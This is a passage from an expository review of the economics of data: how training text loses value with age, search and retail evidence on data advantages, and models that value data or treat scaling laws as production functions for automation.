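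The team then compared training on all past years with training on only the last five. The recent text usually gave lower loss on the following year's web pages and medical papers, but not on scientific preprints. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison supports preferring recent text when there is plenty of it, but doesn't test offloading, where a firm gives up some of its data to make the rest more relevant. Recent data also helped when labels were expensive. With a fixed number of expert-labelled examples of software vulnerabilities, taking them all from the latest year raised accuracy in the next year by an average of 2.6 percentage points.

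Old text is sometimes better than new. Li and colleagues compared a model updated only on each new crawl with one that used older crawls for half of each update. The table shows each model's log perplexity on current material relative to the benchmark model, where lower is better.

| Test material | New crawls only | Half older crawls |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 |
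| Programming answers (Stack Overflow) | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 |

An old archive's value depends on what it covers as well as on its age. Web crawls from before 2016, for example, contain useful material about the software library NumPy, which dates from 1995, but nothing about PyTorch, a library that dates from 2016.

Lower loss on recent text doesn't necessarily mean better performance on recent tasks. Thomas and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did better on questions from more recent news articles but worse at predicting citations in more recent papers. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable overall but often declined faster on tasks about events after their release. These results concern finished models and don't show how much fresh text a developer would need to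 prevent the decline.

### A ceiling on the effective stock

Suppose a firm collects F tokens a year and its text loses half its worth every seven years. The yearly rate of decay is δ = ln 2 / 7, or about 0.099, and the effective stock after t years is

S(t) = (F/δ) × (1 − e^(−δt))

The stock stops growing when a year's decay cancels a year's collection, which happens at

F/δ = 7F / ln 2 ≈ 10.1F

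However long the firm collects data, its data is never worth more than the fresh text it would collect in about ten years. The next table shows the data stock of a firm that collects 10 billion tokens a year.

| Years of collection | Tokens collected (billions) | Effective stock (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 50 |
| 14 | 140 | 76 |
| 21 | 210 | 88 |
| 28 | 280 | 95 |
| No limit | – | 101 |

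Suppose an entrant collects data at the same rate as the incumbent, but has been doing so for seven years and the incumbent for 28. In raw tokens, the incumbent has four times as much data, and on the invented curve its reducible loss is 36 per cent lower. After adjusting for ageing, it has only 1.9 times as much, and its reducible loss is 18 per cent lower. The gap would continue to shrink as both firms approached the same ceiling.

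Ageing does not help an entrant with fewer users in this way. A firm that collects a tenth as much data each year has a ceiling a tenth as high, so the incumbent keeps its tenfold advantage as long as the flows stay the same. On the invented curve, the incumbent's reducible loss would remain 52 per cent lower than the entrant's.

Economic models that treat data as a depreciating asset often assume a constant rate of decay, which is a simplification. The Reddit results suggest that the rate should rise with the size of the stock, which would lower the ceiling for large firms. A mix of short-lived and durable data raises the ceiling. If half the flow has a half-life of three years and the other half a hundred years, the ceiling is 74 years of flow, although the firm would take centuries to get close to it. Such an archive loses value quickly at first and then very slowly, because only the durable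 part is left, so a half-life measured over the first few years would badly underestimate the value that remains.

### What happened when firms had more or less data

Search engines are the most studied case because they learn from records of what people searched for and clicked on. In 2008 a group of European data protection authorities urged them to keep these records for less time. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, used the resulting policy changes as natural experiments. They reasoned that people who get poor results search again, so they used data on UK users to measure what share of the clicks leaving each search engine went to another search page. For each policy change, they compared the affected search engine with its rivals before and after, which removes seasonal effects common to all of them.

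The estimates below are for the shortest comparison window, two months, and their ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. The average search page in the sample received 0.85 per cent of outgoing clicks.

| Policy change | Change in share of clicks (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, from 13 to 3 months (December 2008) | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.22 |
| Bing, from 18 to 6 months (January 2010) | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 |
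| Yahoo, from 3 to 18 months (April 2011) | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.25 |

None of the changes had a statistically significant effect. The Bing estimate is fairly precise and rules out an increase in repeat searches of more than about 3 per cent of the average. The Yahoo estimates are much weaker evidence, since they are compatible with longer records giving a benefit of about a quarter of the average. Over six months, the range for Bing is about as wide as Yahoo's.

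The search engines also gave up less than the retention periods suggest. The policies were mainly about anonymisation, and Microsoft said that it would delete the internet address attached to each search. A search engine can still learn which results people prefer for a query without knowing who they are. Chiou and Tucker's results are therefore better evidence about the value of linking old searches to individual users than about the value of the old searches themselves. Yahoo evidently valued these links, because it returned to an 18-month retention period, explaining that it needed more data on user behaviour to personalise its services.

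Retail forecasts separate two ways of having more data. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts, which can draw on more products (N) or on a longer sales history for each product (T). Statistical theory suggests that the relative error should shrink in proportion to

1/√N + 1/√T

Under this formula, making the history four times longer halves the second term. The forecasts improved with longer histories, but adding more products made essentially no difference. This is some evidence that old data keeps its value, since a product's past sales clearly help to predict its future sales. But a large catalogue gave Amazon little advantage in forecasting any one product, and every seller starts without a history when a product is new. The study measured forecast accuracy, so it can't show how much the better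 forecasts added to profit.

In more recent research, Hunt Allcott and colleagues used Microsoft's search logs to predict how Bing's results would improve if it had Google's records of queries and clicks. According to ProMarket, an economics publication, the share of searches in which users click on the top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, a relative gain of about 5.5 per cent. A 2025 version of their paper concludes that sharing the data may have a limited effect on market shares. Bing already had data from a great many searches of its own. A search engine with very little data could gain much more, because it would be on a steeper part of the learning curve.

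A large field experiment tested how much a smaller search company benefits from access to the market leader's data. The company took search suggestions, the queries offered while a user types, from the leader. For 108 days it randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to a version with or without this source. Losing access made the company's suggestions worse, which reduced clicks on its search results. A 10 per cent fall in clicks on suggestions led to a 1.85 per cent fall in clicks on the top result. But the damage shrank over time, and the longer-term effect was half as large as a short experiment would have indicated. The researchers found suggestive evidence that this happened because relying on the leader's data had slowed the company in building up its own.

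Evidence from other industries is more limited. Valavi and colleagues cite Arnold and colleagues' argument that more data doesn't improve the quality of online advertising, and an experiment in online news by Claussen and colleagues that also distinguishes the flow of data from the stock.

### Does data create a lasting advantage?

The case for a self-reinforcing advantage rests on a loop. A firm with more users collects more data, which improves its product, which attracts more users. Suppose 1 per cent more users bring 1 per cent more data, 1 per cent more data improves quality by a per cent, and 1 per cent better quality attracts b per cent more users. An initial gain of 1 per cent in users then leads to a further gain of ab per cent, then (ab)^2 per cent, and so on. If ab is less than 1, the total is

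1 / (1 − ab) per cent

With a = 0.05 and b = 2, for example, the loop raises an initial gain of 1 per cent to 1.11 per cent. It leads to runaway growth only if ab is at least 1.

The estimate for Bing suggests that a is small for an established search engine. Nobody outside the two companies knows exactly how much Google's logs would add to Microsoft's, but if they would multiply Microsoft's data by ten, and clicks on the top result measure quality, then a is ln(24.8/23.5) / ln 10, or about 0.023. For the loop to run away, a 1 per cent improvement in quality would have to attract 43 per cent more users. An entrant with little data has a larger a, so the loop can be strong early on and weaken as the firm grows.

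But averages may hide the queries that matter most. Digitopoly (2015), an economics blog, argues that many searches occur on Google and never on Bing, especially once location and device type count as part of the search, so Google learns about users' behaviour faster. Chiou and Tucker note that 20 per cent of the searches Google receives each day are ones it hadn't received in the previous 90 days. They suggest this may be why old records add little, since past searches can't help much with new ones. The same figure also supports the opposite view, because if many queries are rare, only a search engine with a very large number of users sees each of them often enough to learn from it.

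According to NC State's account of a talk, Bajari thought the Amazon results seemed inconsistent with a naive version of the loop. They are inconsistent with a loop that works through the number of products, but they don't rule out one that works through the number of customers, which the study did not vary.

A large market share can also have other causes. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) paid some Google users to try Bing and changed the default search engine for others. Many of those paid to try Bing (about a third, according to the 2025 version) wanted to keep using it, and many of those with a new default never switched back. Using a model, the team estimates that removing mistaken beliefs, inattention and the cost of switching would double Bing's market share. This is good evidence that Google's share overstates its advantage in quality.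 It doesn't show how Google achieved that quality, and past data may have contributed.

The ageing studies shift the dispute from stored data to the flow of new data. Valavi and colleagues argue that growing firms should come to rely on new data more than on their archives, and they acknowledge that this makes a large user base more important and raises the possibility of market dominance. Ageing also affects what a regulator can achieve by making an incumbent share its data. If the incumbent transferred its archive only once, data with a seven-year half-life would lose half its value to the entrant in that time, and world news would do so in about three years. A continuing feed would keep its value, but the experiment with search suggestions indicates that an entrant that depends on one may be slower to build up its own data.

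## Economic theory: data as an asset that improves forecasts

Search engines and retailers use records of past customers to predict what the next ones will want. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) is an economic theory of this use of data. A firm's sales produce data, the data improves its forecasts, and better forecasts improve its goods. The theory is about customer records rather than training text, and it assumes that forecasts improve with data much faster than language models improve with data.

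### Forecasting a moving target

Each firm in the model has to choose a production technique without knowing which one is best. For a clothes shop, this might be how many winter coats to stock. The best choice is θ + ε, where θ is a part that changes gradually, like fashion, and ε is a shock that no data can predict, like a freak week of weather. If the firm chooses a, the quality of its goods is

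A = g((a − θ − ε)²)

where g falls as the squared error grows. In the simplest version, quality is a maximum, Ā, minus the squared error. The firm's output, adjusted for quality, is A × k^α, where k is its capital and α (unrelated to the model-size exponent) sets how fast production rises with capital.

The gradual part drifts according to

θ_t = θ̄ + ρ(θ_(t−1) − θ̄) + η_t

so in each period it keeps a fraction ρ of its distance from the long-run average θ̄ and receives a random change η_t with variance σ_θ². The firm does best by choosing its forecast of θ. Farboodi and Veldkamp define its stock of knowledge, Ω, as the precision of that forecast:

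Ω = 1 / E[(forecast of θ − θ)²]

A firm with an expected squared error of 0.04 has a stock Ω of 25, and if the error falls to 0.01, the stock rises to 100. In the simplest version, expected quality is Ā − 1/Ω − σ_u², where σ_u² is the variance of the unpredictable shock. Without that shock, a firm could work out θ exactly from the quality of the goods it had just made, and its older data would be useless.

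### How knowledge grows and decays

Independent observations add precision linearly. If each has a noise variance of σ_ε², then n observations add n/σ_ε² to the stock. The next period's stock is

Ω′ = 1 / (ρ²/Ω + σ_θ²) + n/σ_ε²

The first term is the old knowledge that remains after the drift, and the second is new data. The amount of new data depends on production: n = z × k^α, where z is the number of observations the firm gets from each unit it makes.

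The share of knowledge lost to drift is 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ_θ²Ω), which rises with the stock Ω. If ρ = 1 and σ_θ² = 0.01, a stock of 10 shrinks to 9.1 in one period, a loss of 9 per cent, while a stock of 100 shrinks to 50. An infinite stock would shrink to 100. Similarly, Valavi and colleagues proved that an infinite amount of outdated text is worth only a finite amount of current text.

Firms can also trade data. A buyer adds the purchased precision to its stock. A seller keeps a copy but loses a fraction of what it sold, which stands for lost market power or the effect of privacy rules. The value of a firm with stock Ω is then

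V(Ω) = max [P × E(A) × k^α − rk − pq − Ψ + V(Ω′)/(1 + r)]

The firm chooses its capital k and the amount of data q that it buys (negative if it sells). P is the price of a unit of quality, r is both the cost of capital and the discount rate, and p is the price of data. Ψ is the cost of adjusting to a different amount of data, for example by hiring staff and installing new computer systems. The last term is the firm's discounted value in the next period, with its new stock of knowledge. The slope of V with respect to Ω is the marginal value of data to the firm, which is the most it would pay for one more unit of precision.

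### Increasing returns when data is scarce

The model has a feedback loop like the one in the debate over search engines, but here a firm with better forecasts earns more from each unit, so it expands and collects more data. The table shows a simplified version in which the firm ignores the future value of data, doesn't trade it and pays no adjustment costs. A perfect forecast gives a quality of 1, α is 0.4, ρ is 1 and σ_θ² is 0.05. At a quality of 1, the firm would gain 2 units of precision per period.

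| Stock of knowledge | Expected quality | Precision gained | Precision lost to drift | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 0.18 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.77 | 1.38 | 0.39 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.81 | −0.01 |

Knowledge grows slowly at first, then faster, and stops at a stock of about 7, so its path over time is S-shaped. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that a single newcomer follows such a path if the other firms have stopped growing, adjustment costs are low enough, the price of goods is high enough and α is below one half. With other parameters, returns can diminish from the start. When all firms begin with little data and grow together, good products are scarce, and their high prices speed up early growth. A lone newcomer doesn't get these high prices, because its competitors already sell good products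 cheaply.

A new firm whose expected quality without data is below zero must make a loss before it can make a profit. It produces at a loss because its sales generate data. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost 2.8 billion dollars in its early years. The comparison is only suggestive, since Amazon was also building warehouses and a brand.

### Goods in exchange for data

Because each sale also produces data, a firm can gain from selling below cost. Suppose an app costs 2 dollars per user to provide and each user's data is worth 3 dollars to the firm. The firm gains 1 dollar per user by giving the app away. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this data barter, in which the user gives the firm data instead of money.

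The same reasoning also applies to goods with a positive price. A shop that would otherwise charge 100 dollars for a coat might charge 99 if the record of the sale is worth a dollar. National accounts include the 99 dollars but not the dollar's worth of data. The model thus implies that gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy's output, is too low even outside the digital sector.

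The value of data to firms can differ from its value to society. In the basic model, firms collect the socially efficient amount. But if one firm's better forecasts help it win customers from others, firms collect too much. In the extreme case, the losses to competitors cancel all the gains, and data has no social value although every firm would still pay for it.

### Two limits on growth, and an exception

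In the long run, data has diminishing returns for two reasons. First, a forecast error can't fall below zero, and even a perfect forecast gives only a finite quality. The firm in the table stops at a quality of 0.86, so infinite data could improve its goods by only about 17 per cent. Second, some events are unpredictable, so firms can't reach even that limit. Data alone could sustain growth only if perfect forecasts made infinite output possible and nothing relevant to production were random.

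The exception is data that feeds research. In this version of the model, a good forecast adds to the quality the firm has already reached:

A_t = A_(t−1) + max(0, ΔA_t)

A better forecast makes the improvement ΔA larger, and the firm keeps that improvement. Even a constant level of accuracy can therefore raise quality in every period. Improvements of constant size become a shrinking percentage of existing quality, however, so exponential growth requires improvements proportional to existing quality. Farboodi and Veldkamp note that this version makes sense only if transaction records can lead to discoveries that sustain growth. They recommend measuring data used for research separately.

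They also argue that Jones and Tonetti miss the conflict between increasing and diminishing returns because their model has data raise productivity directly and doesn't include prediction.

### One doubling under each law

Returns diminish much faster in this model than in language-model training. Suppose a firm has 100 independent observations, each with a noise variance of 1, and there is no drift or earlier information. Its error variance is 0.01, and doubling the data halves this to 0.005. One more observation lowers the variance by about 1/n², which is 0.0001 when the firm has 100 observations and 0.000025 when it has 200.

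With the corrected Chinchilla constants, a language model's data penalty is 0.085 at 1 trillion tokens and 0.066 at 2 trillion, so doubling the data removes only 22 per cent of the penalty. The gain from another billion tokens falls from 0.000031 to 0.000012, which is 39 per cent of its earlier value, compared with 25 per cent for the firm's next observation. In general, doubling the data divides its marginal value by 2^(β+1).

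| Task | Exponent | Remaining error removed by doubling | Marginal value after doubling (before = 100) | Data needed to remove 90% of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting one quantity | 1 | 50% | 25 | 10 times |
| Language model, corrected Chinchilla | 0.366 | 22% | 39 | 540 times |
| Translation, Hestness and colleagues | 0.128 | 8% | 46 | 65 million times |

The translation row describes the whole error, because its curve has no floor.

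After ten doublings, the firm's error variance falls to 0.1 per cent of its starting value, while the language model's data penalty falls only to 8 per cent. A data-value model that applied the 1/n rule to training text would therefore greatly overstate the gains from the early doublings and understate those from the later ones.

For a model with a fixed number of unknowns and enough data, the reducible loss falls roughly as 1/n, as squared forecast error does, so the difference between the two measures doesn't explain the gap. Hestness and colleagues show that when a weighted coin's probability is estimated by counting flips, the error falls as 1/√n, an exponent of 0.5. This is the same law, because the square of that error falls as 1/n.

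A more likely explanation is the number of things to learn. The firm estimates one quantity, while a language model has to learn a vast number of facts and patterns, most of them rare. Farboodi and Veldkamp also have a version with many product attributes, each with its own drifting target. If the number of attributes is fixed and the firm keeps observing all of them, the total error before drift still eventually falls as 1/n. But if there are infinitely many attributes, with frequencies that follow the power law in *Learning Curve Theory*, and the firm weights each attribute's error by its frequency, this total falls as n^(−a/(a+1)), the slower rate that Hutter derived for memorised items. So the same rule for adding precision can produce either curve. This doesn't show that language models learn this way, and Hutter calls the frequency model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep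 learning.

Drift also reduces the benefit of doubling the flow of data. In the earlier example with σ_θ² = 0.01, a firm that gains 1 unit of precision per period ends up with a stock of 10.5. Permanently doubling the flow raises the stock to 15.2, which cuts the error variance by 31 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without drift.

### Data worth 3 to 6 per cent of GDP

To estimate how much GDP misses, Farboodi and Veldkamp compared the sales forecasts that US public companies publish with their actual sales. They used each year's average squared error to measure the stock of knowledge. They then calculated the value of a representative firm with and without one year's new data. The difference suggests that GDP should have been 3 to 6 per cent higher in each year from 2003 to 2018.

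The calibrated model also shows roughly how close firms are to the limit. Without any data, GDP would have been 12 per cent lower in 2003 and 22 per cent lower in 2018. With infinite data, it would have been almost 30 per cent higher in 2003 but only 12 per cent higher in 2018.

These figures rely on several proxies. The calibration uses errors in sales forecasts in place of errors about the best technique, and it takes the drift parameters from a national productivity series. It sets the 2003 level using an official estimate that firms invested 72 billion dollars in their own data that year. The paper gives this as 0.25 per cent of GDP, but US GDP was about 11.5 trillion dollars, so the share was closer to 0.6 per cent. Farboodi and Veldkamp find that this starting value has almost no effect on the results after five years, so any error would mainly affect the early estimates.

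The depreciation rate matters more. With a constant rate of 6.6 per cent a year, based on an accounting rule that spreads the cost over 15 years, the estimated value of data is about half as large. Slower depreciation lowers the estimate because the method measures the stock of data from forecast errors and then calculates how much new data arrived. Maintaining a stock that decays slowly takes less new data.

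### A lower estimate from the same kind of forecasts

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, used a similar model and also measured knowledge from company guidance, but arrived at about 1.5 per cent of GDP. They worked in five steps:

1. They calculated squared forecast errors for 12,525 annual forecasts from 2003 to 2022. Because a few very large errors dominate the average, they adjusted the results to represent the median firm. After removing unpredictable noise, its forecast variance is 0.0018, which gives a precision of 563.
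2. As a benchmark for public information, they predicted each firm's revenue, relative to its assets, from the previous year's figure. The precision of this forecast is 159 for the median firm. They attribute the remaining 404 to the firm's private data.
3. They used the model's depreciation formula, which gives a loss of about 76 per cent a year. To keep the private stock at 404, the firm must therefore gain about 308 units of precision each year.
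4. They estimated that a 1 per cent smaller squared error goes with 0.011 per cent more gross profit. Profitable firms also collect more data, so the team fitted the model to the effect of profit on later forecasts as well.
5. The model values a year's new data at about 700 dollars per employee, in 2002 dollars. Multiplied by total US employment, this comes to about 0.75 per cent of GDP, which the team then doubled.

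The estimate is doubled to count data as both an investment and a payment. If a customer barters data worth 1 dollar for food worth 1 dollar, the accounts record nothing, although they would have recorded 2 dollars if the data and food had been sold separately. Firms with market power can give customers less than their data is worth, but adjusting for typical markups lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the firms in the sample gives a lower bound of 0.1 per cent of GDP.

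The estimate is sensitive to the method. Five months earlier, a draft of *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp, 2025) put the missing value at about 4 per cent of GDP, rising to 6 per cent, and the value per employee at about 2,000 dollars. The draft related forecast errors to revenue instead of gross profit, and it didn't control for permanent differences between firms.

The gap between the two papers' estimates is larger than it appears from the headline figures. Farboodi and Veldkamp count the value of data once, so the comparable figure from Bhutani and colleagues is 0.75 per cent, a quarter to an eighth of Farboodi and Veldkamp's. Much of the gap is probably because precision lasts longer under Farboodi and Veldkamp's parameters, which makes it worth far more. With those parameters (ρ = 0.98 and σ_θ² = 0.0026) and the newer sample's average squared error of 0.0205,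 the depreciation formula gives a loss of about 8 per cent a year instead of 76.

### Why the lower figure may still be too high

In *Comment on “The Missing Value of Data”*, Fernald (2026) accepts that the method captures something new but argues for a figure of about 0.5 per cent. Fernald first removes the doubling, because the original paper assumes the value of barter rather than measuring it. Many payments for data already appear correctly in the accounts. If a pharmacy sells a loyalty-card holder two bottles of shampoo for the price of one, the accounts record two bottles at half price, so no consumption is missing.

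Fernald then takes off another third because the benchmark for public information uses only the previous year's results, while companies issue most guidance in the first quarter, when newer public information is available. In early 2008, for example, a forecast based on 2007 revenue was far too optimistic, but companies could already see the downturn in public statistics. The method counts their better forecasts as a surge in private data.

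Fernald calls the reduction of a third subjective, but a calculation from Bhutani and colleagues' figures shows that a modest error in the benchmark is enough to justify a correction of that size. For the median firm, a reduction of 0.001 in forecast variance is worth about 3.5 million dollars. A year's new data lowers the variance from 0.0039 to 0.0018, so it is worth a little over 7 million dollars. If the precision of public information were 200 instead of 159, the firm would need less private data to reach the same accuracy, and the value of the year's data would fall by about 30 per cent.

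In a second published response, *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data*, Papanikolaou (2026) questions whether better forecasts cause higher profits. Good managers may make accurate forecasts and also run the firm well in other ways. Comparing each firm only with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences in management, halved the estimated link between forecasts and profit from 0.022 to 0.011. A new chief executive could still improve both forecasts and profit. Papanikolaou suggests using privacy laws as a natural experiment, since they restrict some firms' data more than others' for reasons unrelated to management.

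One of the paper's tests adds to this doubt. Firms in industries that employ more data workers made smaller forecast errors but had slightly lower gross profits. Bhutani and colleagues take this as a reason to value data through forecasts rather than through the labour that processes it, but one would also expect this result if forecasts contributed little to profit.

Other problems could make the estimate too low. Managers can misjudge the information they have, so a firm with plenty of data may forecast badly and appear to have little. In the model, data is also valuable only because it lowers the average squared error, while firms may care most about avoiding rare disasters such as running out of stock or cash. In 2020, forecast errors jumped and the estimated value of new data collapsed, but Papanikolaou points out that information about what could go wrong may have been especially valuable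 that year.

Fernald also stresses that the measure is narrow. Google's data is valuable mainly because the whole business depends on it, and better forecasts of its revenue capture little of that value. A separate official estimate puts US firms' uncounted investment in their own databases at about 3 per cent of GDP in 2022, six times Fernald's figure for forecasting.

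## Economic theory: scaling laws used as production functions

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, data can improve a firm's goods only up to a limit, because no forecast can be better than perfect. In two other economic models, productivity is a power of the amount of data, as in a scaling law without a floor on loss, so it rises without limit as data accumulates.

### What firms gain by sharing data

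In the model of Jones and Tonetti, a firm with L workers and an amount of data D produces

Y = D^η × L

The exponent η is the data elasticity. With the same workers, 1 per cent more data raises output by η per cent. Nonrivalry makes increasing returns possible. Doubling the workers alone doubles output, but doubling workers and data together multiplies output by 2^(1+η), or about 2.08 if η is 0.06.

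Each unit that customers buy generates one unit of data, and firms can also learn from one another's customers:

D = [αx + (1 − α)sN] × Y

N is the number of firms, x is the share of its own customers' data that a firm uses, and s is the share of other firms' data that it can use. The constant α weights a firm's own data against other firms' data. More output brings more data, which raises output again. This feedback would make output infinite if η reached 1, but it is weak with η at 0.06, where 1 per cent more workers raise a firm's output by 1.06 per cent.

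In a 2020 presentation, Jones and Tonetti compared four ways of deciding who may use data. Their welfare figures account for people's loss of privacy.

| Arrangement | Data that other firms can use | Consumption per person | Welfare (best possible = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 66% | 18.6 | 100 |
| Consumers own the data | 59% | 18.3 | 99 |
| Firms own the data | 16% | 16.0 | 89 |
| The law bans sharing | 0% | 7.3 | 34 |

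Firms share too little data because they fear competitors, while consumers don't have that fear and sell their data to many firms. A ban on sharing causes a surprisingly large loss for such a small elasticity, η. The printed results match an η of 0.08, although the list of parameters gives 0.06. The example has about 66,500 firms, so a ban cuts the data available to each of them by a factor of more than 40,000. Consumption falls by that factor raised to the power η/(1 − η), which is 0.087, so it falls by a factor of about 2.5.

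The result therefore depends on how many firms have data that is useful to one another. Jones and Tonetti assume that every firm's data is equally useful to the others, and suggest that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. With ten firms instead of 66,500, the same formula gives a factor of only about 1.2.

### How Jones and Tonetti chose the elasticity

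Machine-learning error curves do appear in the 2019 working-paper version of the article, but Jones and Tonetti did not use them to set η. They started from the share of GDP that the economy spends on data, which in their model is

η/(1 − η) × (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which buyers reduce their relative purchases of a product when its relative price rises by 1 per cent. With σ at its standard value of 4, a data share of 5 per cent gives an η of 0.0625, and a share of 10 per cent gives 0.118. Jones and Tonetti call the 5 per cent "a casual guess" and regard 10 per cent as a solid upper bound. They use 0.06 as their main value of η and also try 0.03 and 0.12.

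They then looked at image recognition, using experiments by researchers at Google and Facebook. The Google experiments used between 10 million and 300 million images. Fitting power laws to the error rates gave five estimates of the exponent β, from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. At the mean exponent, doubling the number of images raises the reciprocal of the error rate by 5.9 per cent. In the Google experiments, the error rate showed no sign of levelling off.

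The mean of 0.082 is close to 0.06, but Jones and Tonetti don't treat the two numbers as confirming each other, because η equals β only if productivity is the inverse of the error rate. They see no reason why it has to be. Productivity might be the error rate raised to some other power, and nobody knows which. They use the image results only as support for the power-law form. They also suspect that their main conclusions about sharing would hold if the returns to data were bounded, and say they chose an unbounded form because it is easier to work with.

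### From loss to the productivity of machines

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, take the step that Jones and Tonetti declined to take. Their economy makes one final good out of many tasks, such as drafting contracts or performing surgery. Either people or capital, which includes computers and robots, can do each task, and whichever is cheaper does it. People are equally productive at every task. The productivity of capital in task i is

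f_i × D_i^η

where D_i is the data about that task, f_i says how well the task lends itself to learning from data, and η lies between 0 and 1. The derivation from a scaling law has three steps:

1. They take a simplified form of the Chinchilla equation, loss ≈ 1/N^α + 1/D^β, where N is the number of parameters. This form leaves out the irreducible loss, E.
2. They assume that compute is plentiful and data is scarce. N is then very large, the first term vanishes, and loss is about 1/D^β.
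3. They assume that productivity is the reciprocal of loss, perhaps raised to some power. If that power is m, productivity is proportional to D^(mβ), so η = mβ.

They call the third assumption "substantial" and give no measurement of m. If m is 1, the published Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 becomes the data elasticity, and ten times as much data makes capital about 1.9 times as productive (10^0.28). Their simulations use an η of 0.2.

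In the formula, people are better at a task when data is scarce because they learn from fewer examples, while machines learn slowly but keep improving long after the data exceeds what a person could absorb. For tasks that machines initially can't do, Farboodi and colleagues suggest subtracting a constant C_i from capital's productivity, with zero as the minimum. Machines can then start only once the data reaches (C_i/f_i)^(1/η). With η at 0.2, a task with twice the constant needs 32 times as much data before machines can start. The authors think that hired experts, who already write training examples for AI companies, may get such tasks past this threshold.

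A further problem with borrowing β from language-model pretraining is that it is estimated mostly from web pages, while the data that matters in this economy consists of records of work, such as call transcripts or a law firm's past cases. Developers increasingly use task-specific data in reinforcement learning, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

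A modeller can measure the scaling curve on the task itself instead of borrowing an exponent. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) does this for image classification. The researchers fine-tuned a vision model under 80 settings, varying task complexity, the amount of data, model size and training length, and let the constants of the scaling law change with task complexity. They use the fitted law as a production function for the quality of the AI. This is a better basis than an exponent from another field, but the measurements have to be repeated for every kind of work.

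### Work that produces its own training data

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, data about a task grows by exactly the amount of the task that the economy performs:

D_i(t) = D_i(0) + total output of task i up to time t

Work on a task produces data whether people or machines do it, so people who still do a task are producing the data that will train machines to do it. In the main version of the model, total capital and labour are fixed, so data is the only source of growth.

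The mechanism is easiest to see in a simplified version where all tasks are identical. Suppose there is one unit each of capital and labour. People produce 1 unit per period and machines produce D^0.28, where D is the amount of data about each task. Total output is then 1 + D^0.28, and people do a share 1/(1 + D^0.28) of the tasks. The table starts with the amount of data at which people and machines are equally productive.

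| Data per task | Productivity of capital | Total output | Share of tasks done by people | Periods elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 34% | 4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 22% | 26 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 13% | 164 |
| 10,000 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 7% | 941 |

Output rises sevenfold, but the wage doesn't change. A worker makes 1 unit per period at both the start and the end, and each unit sells for the same price, so all the growth goes to the owners of capital.

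### Which tasks machines take over

When tasks differ, the outcome depends on σ, which in this model measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another, instead of one product for another. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements. For example, a building needs both an architect's drawings and a working lift, and more drawings don't make up for a missing lift.

Farboodi and colleagues prove that if σ is at most 1/η, machines eventually do all the tasks, whatever data the economy starts with. For complements, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose automation stopped while people still did some tasks. Those tasks would go on generating data, so machines would get better at them without limit. Machines would also become cheaper relative to people, because the automated tasks would be abundant and the remaining ones scarce. Eventually a machine would be cheaper than a person for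 one more task, so automation can't have stopped. The argument works for any formula in which productivity grows without limit as data grows, not only a power law.

If σ is between 1 and 1/η, the economy favours the tasks that machines already do well, and these tasks collect data fastest. Diminishing returns still keep them from pulling away for ever. In the long run, the ratio of data between two tasks approaches

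(f_i/f_j)^(σ/(1 − ση))

Farboodi and colleagues call this "balanced" data, but the amount of data can differ greatly between tasks. If η is 0.2 and one task is twice as good at using data as another, it gets about 1.5 times as much data when σ is 0.5, and about a million times as much when σ is 4.

When σ exceeds 1/η, diminishing returns are too weak to stop capital from concentrating in the tasks with the most data. Those tasks then gain still more data and attract still more capital. If tasks differ enough in how well they use data, people keep some tasks permanently, and the automated share can even shrink. Full automation seems the more relevant case, however, because with η at 0.2, σ would have to exceed 5 for this to happen. Jones and Tonetti's standard value for competing products is 4, and tasks in the same production process are probably harder to substitute for each other than competing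 products are.

### Slow automation and stagnant wages

Full automation takes a very long time in this model. With fixed capital, data eventually grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), where t is time. The share of tasks left to people is proportional to D^(−η), so it falls as

t^(−η/(1−η))

Farboodi and colleagues prove that this rate holds when tasks differ, provided σ is below 1/η. People's share falls as a power law in time, so each halving takes a fixed multiple of the time already passed. The table shows how strongly the rate depends on η.

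| Data elasticity, η | Basis | Capital productivity after ten times the data | Time needed to halve people's share of tasks | Highest σ that ensures full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Jones and Tonetti's benchmark | 1.15 times | 52,000 times as long | 16.7 |
| 0.2 | Farboodi and colleagues' simulations | 1.6 times | 16 times as long | 5 |
| 0.28 | Published Chinchilla β | 1.9 times | 6 times as long | 3.6 |
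| 0.366 | Corrected Chinchilla β | 2.3 times | 3.3 times as long | 2.7 |

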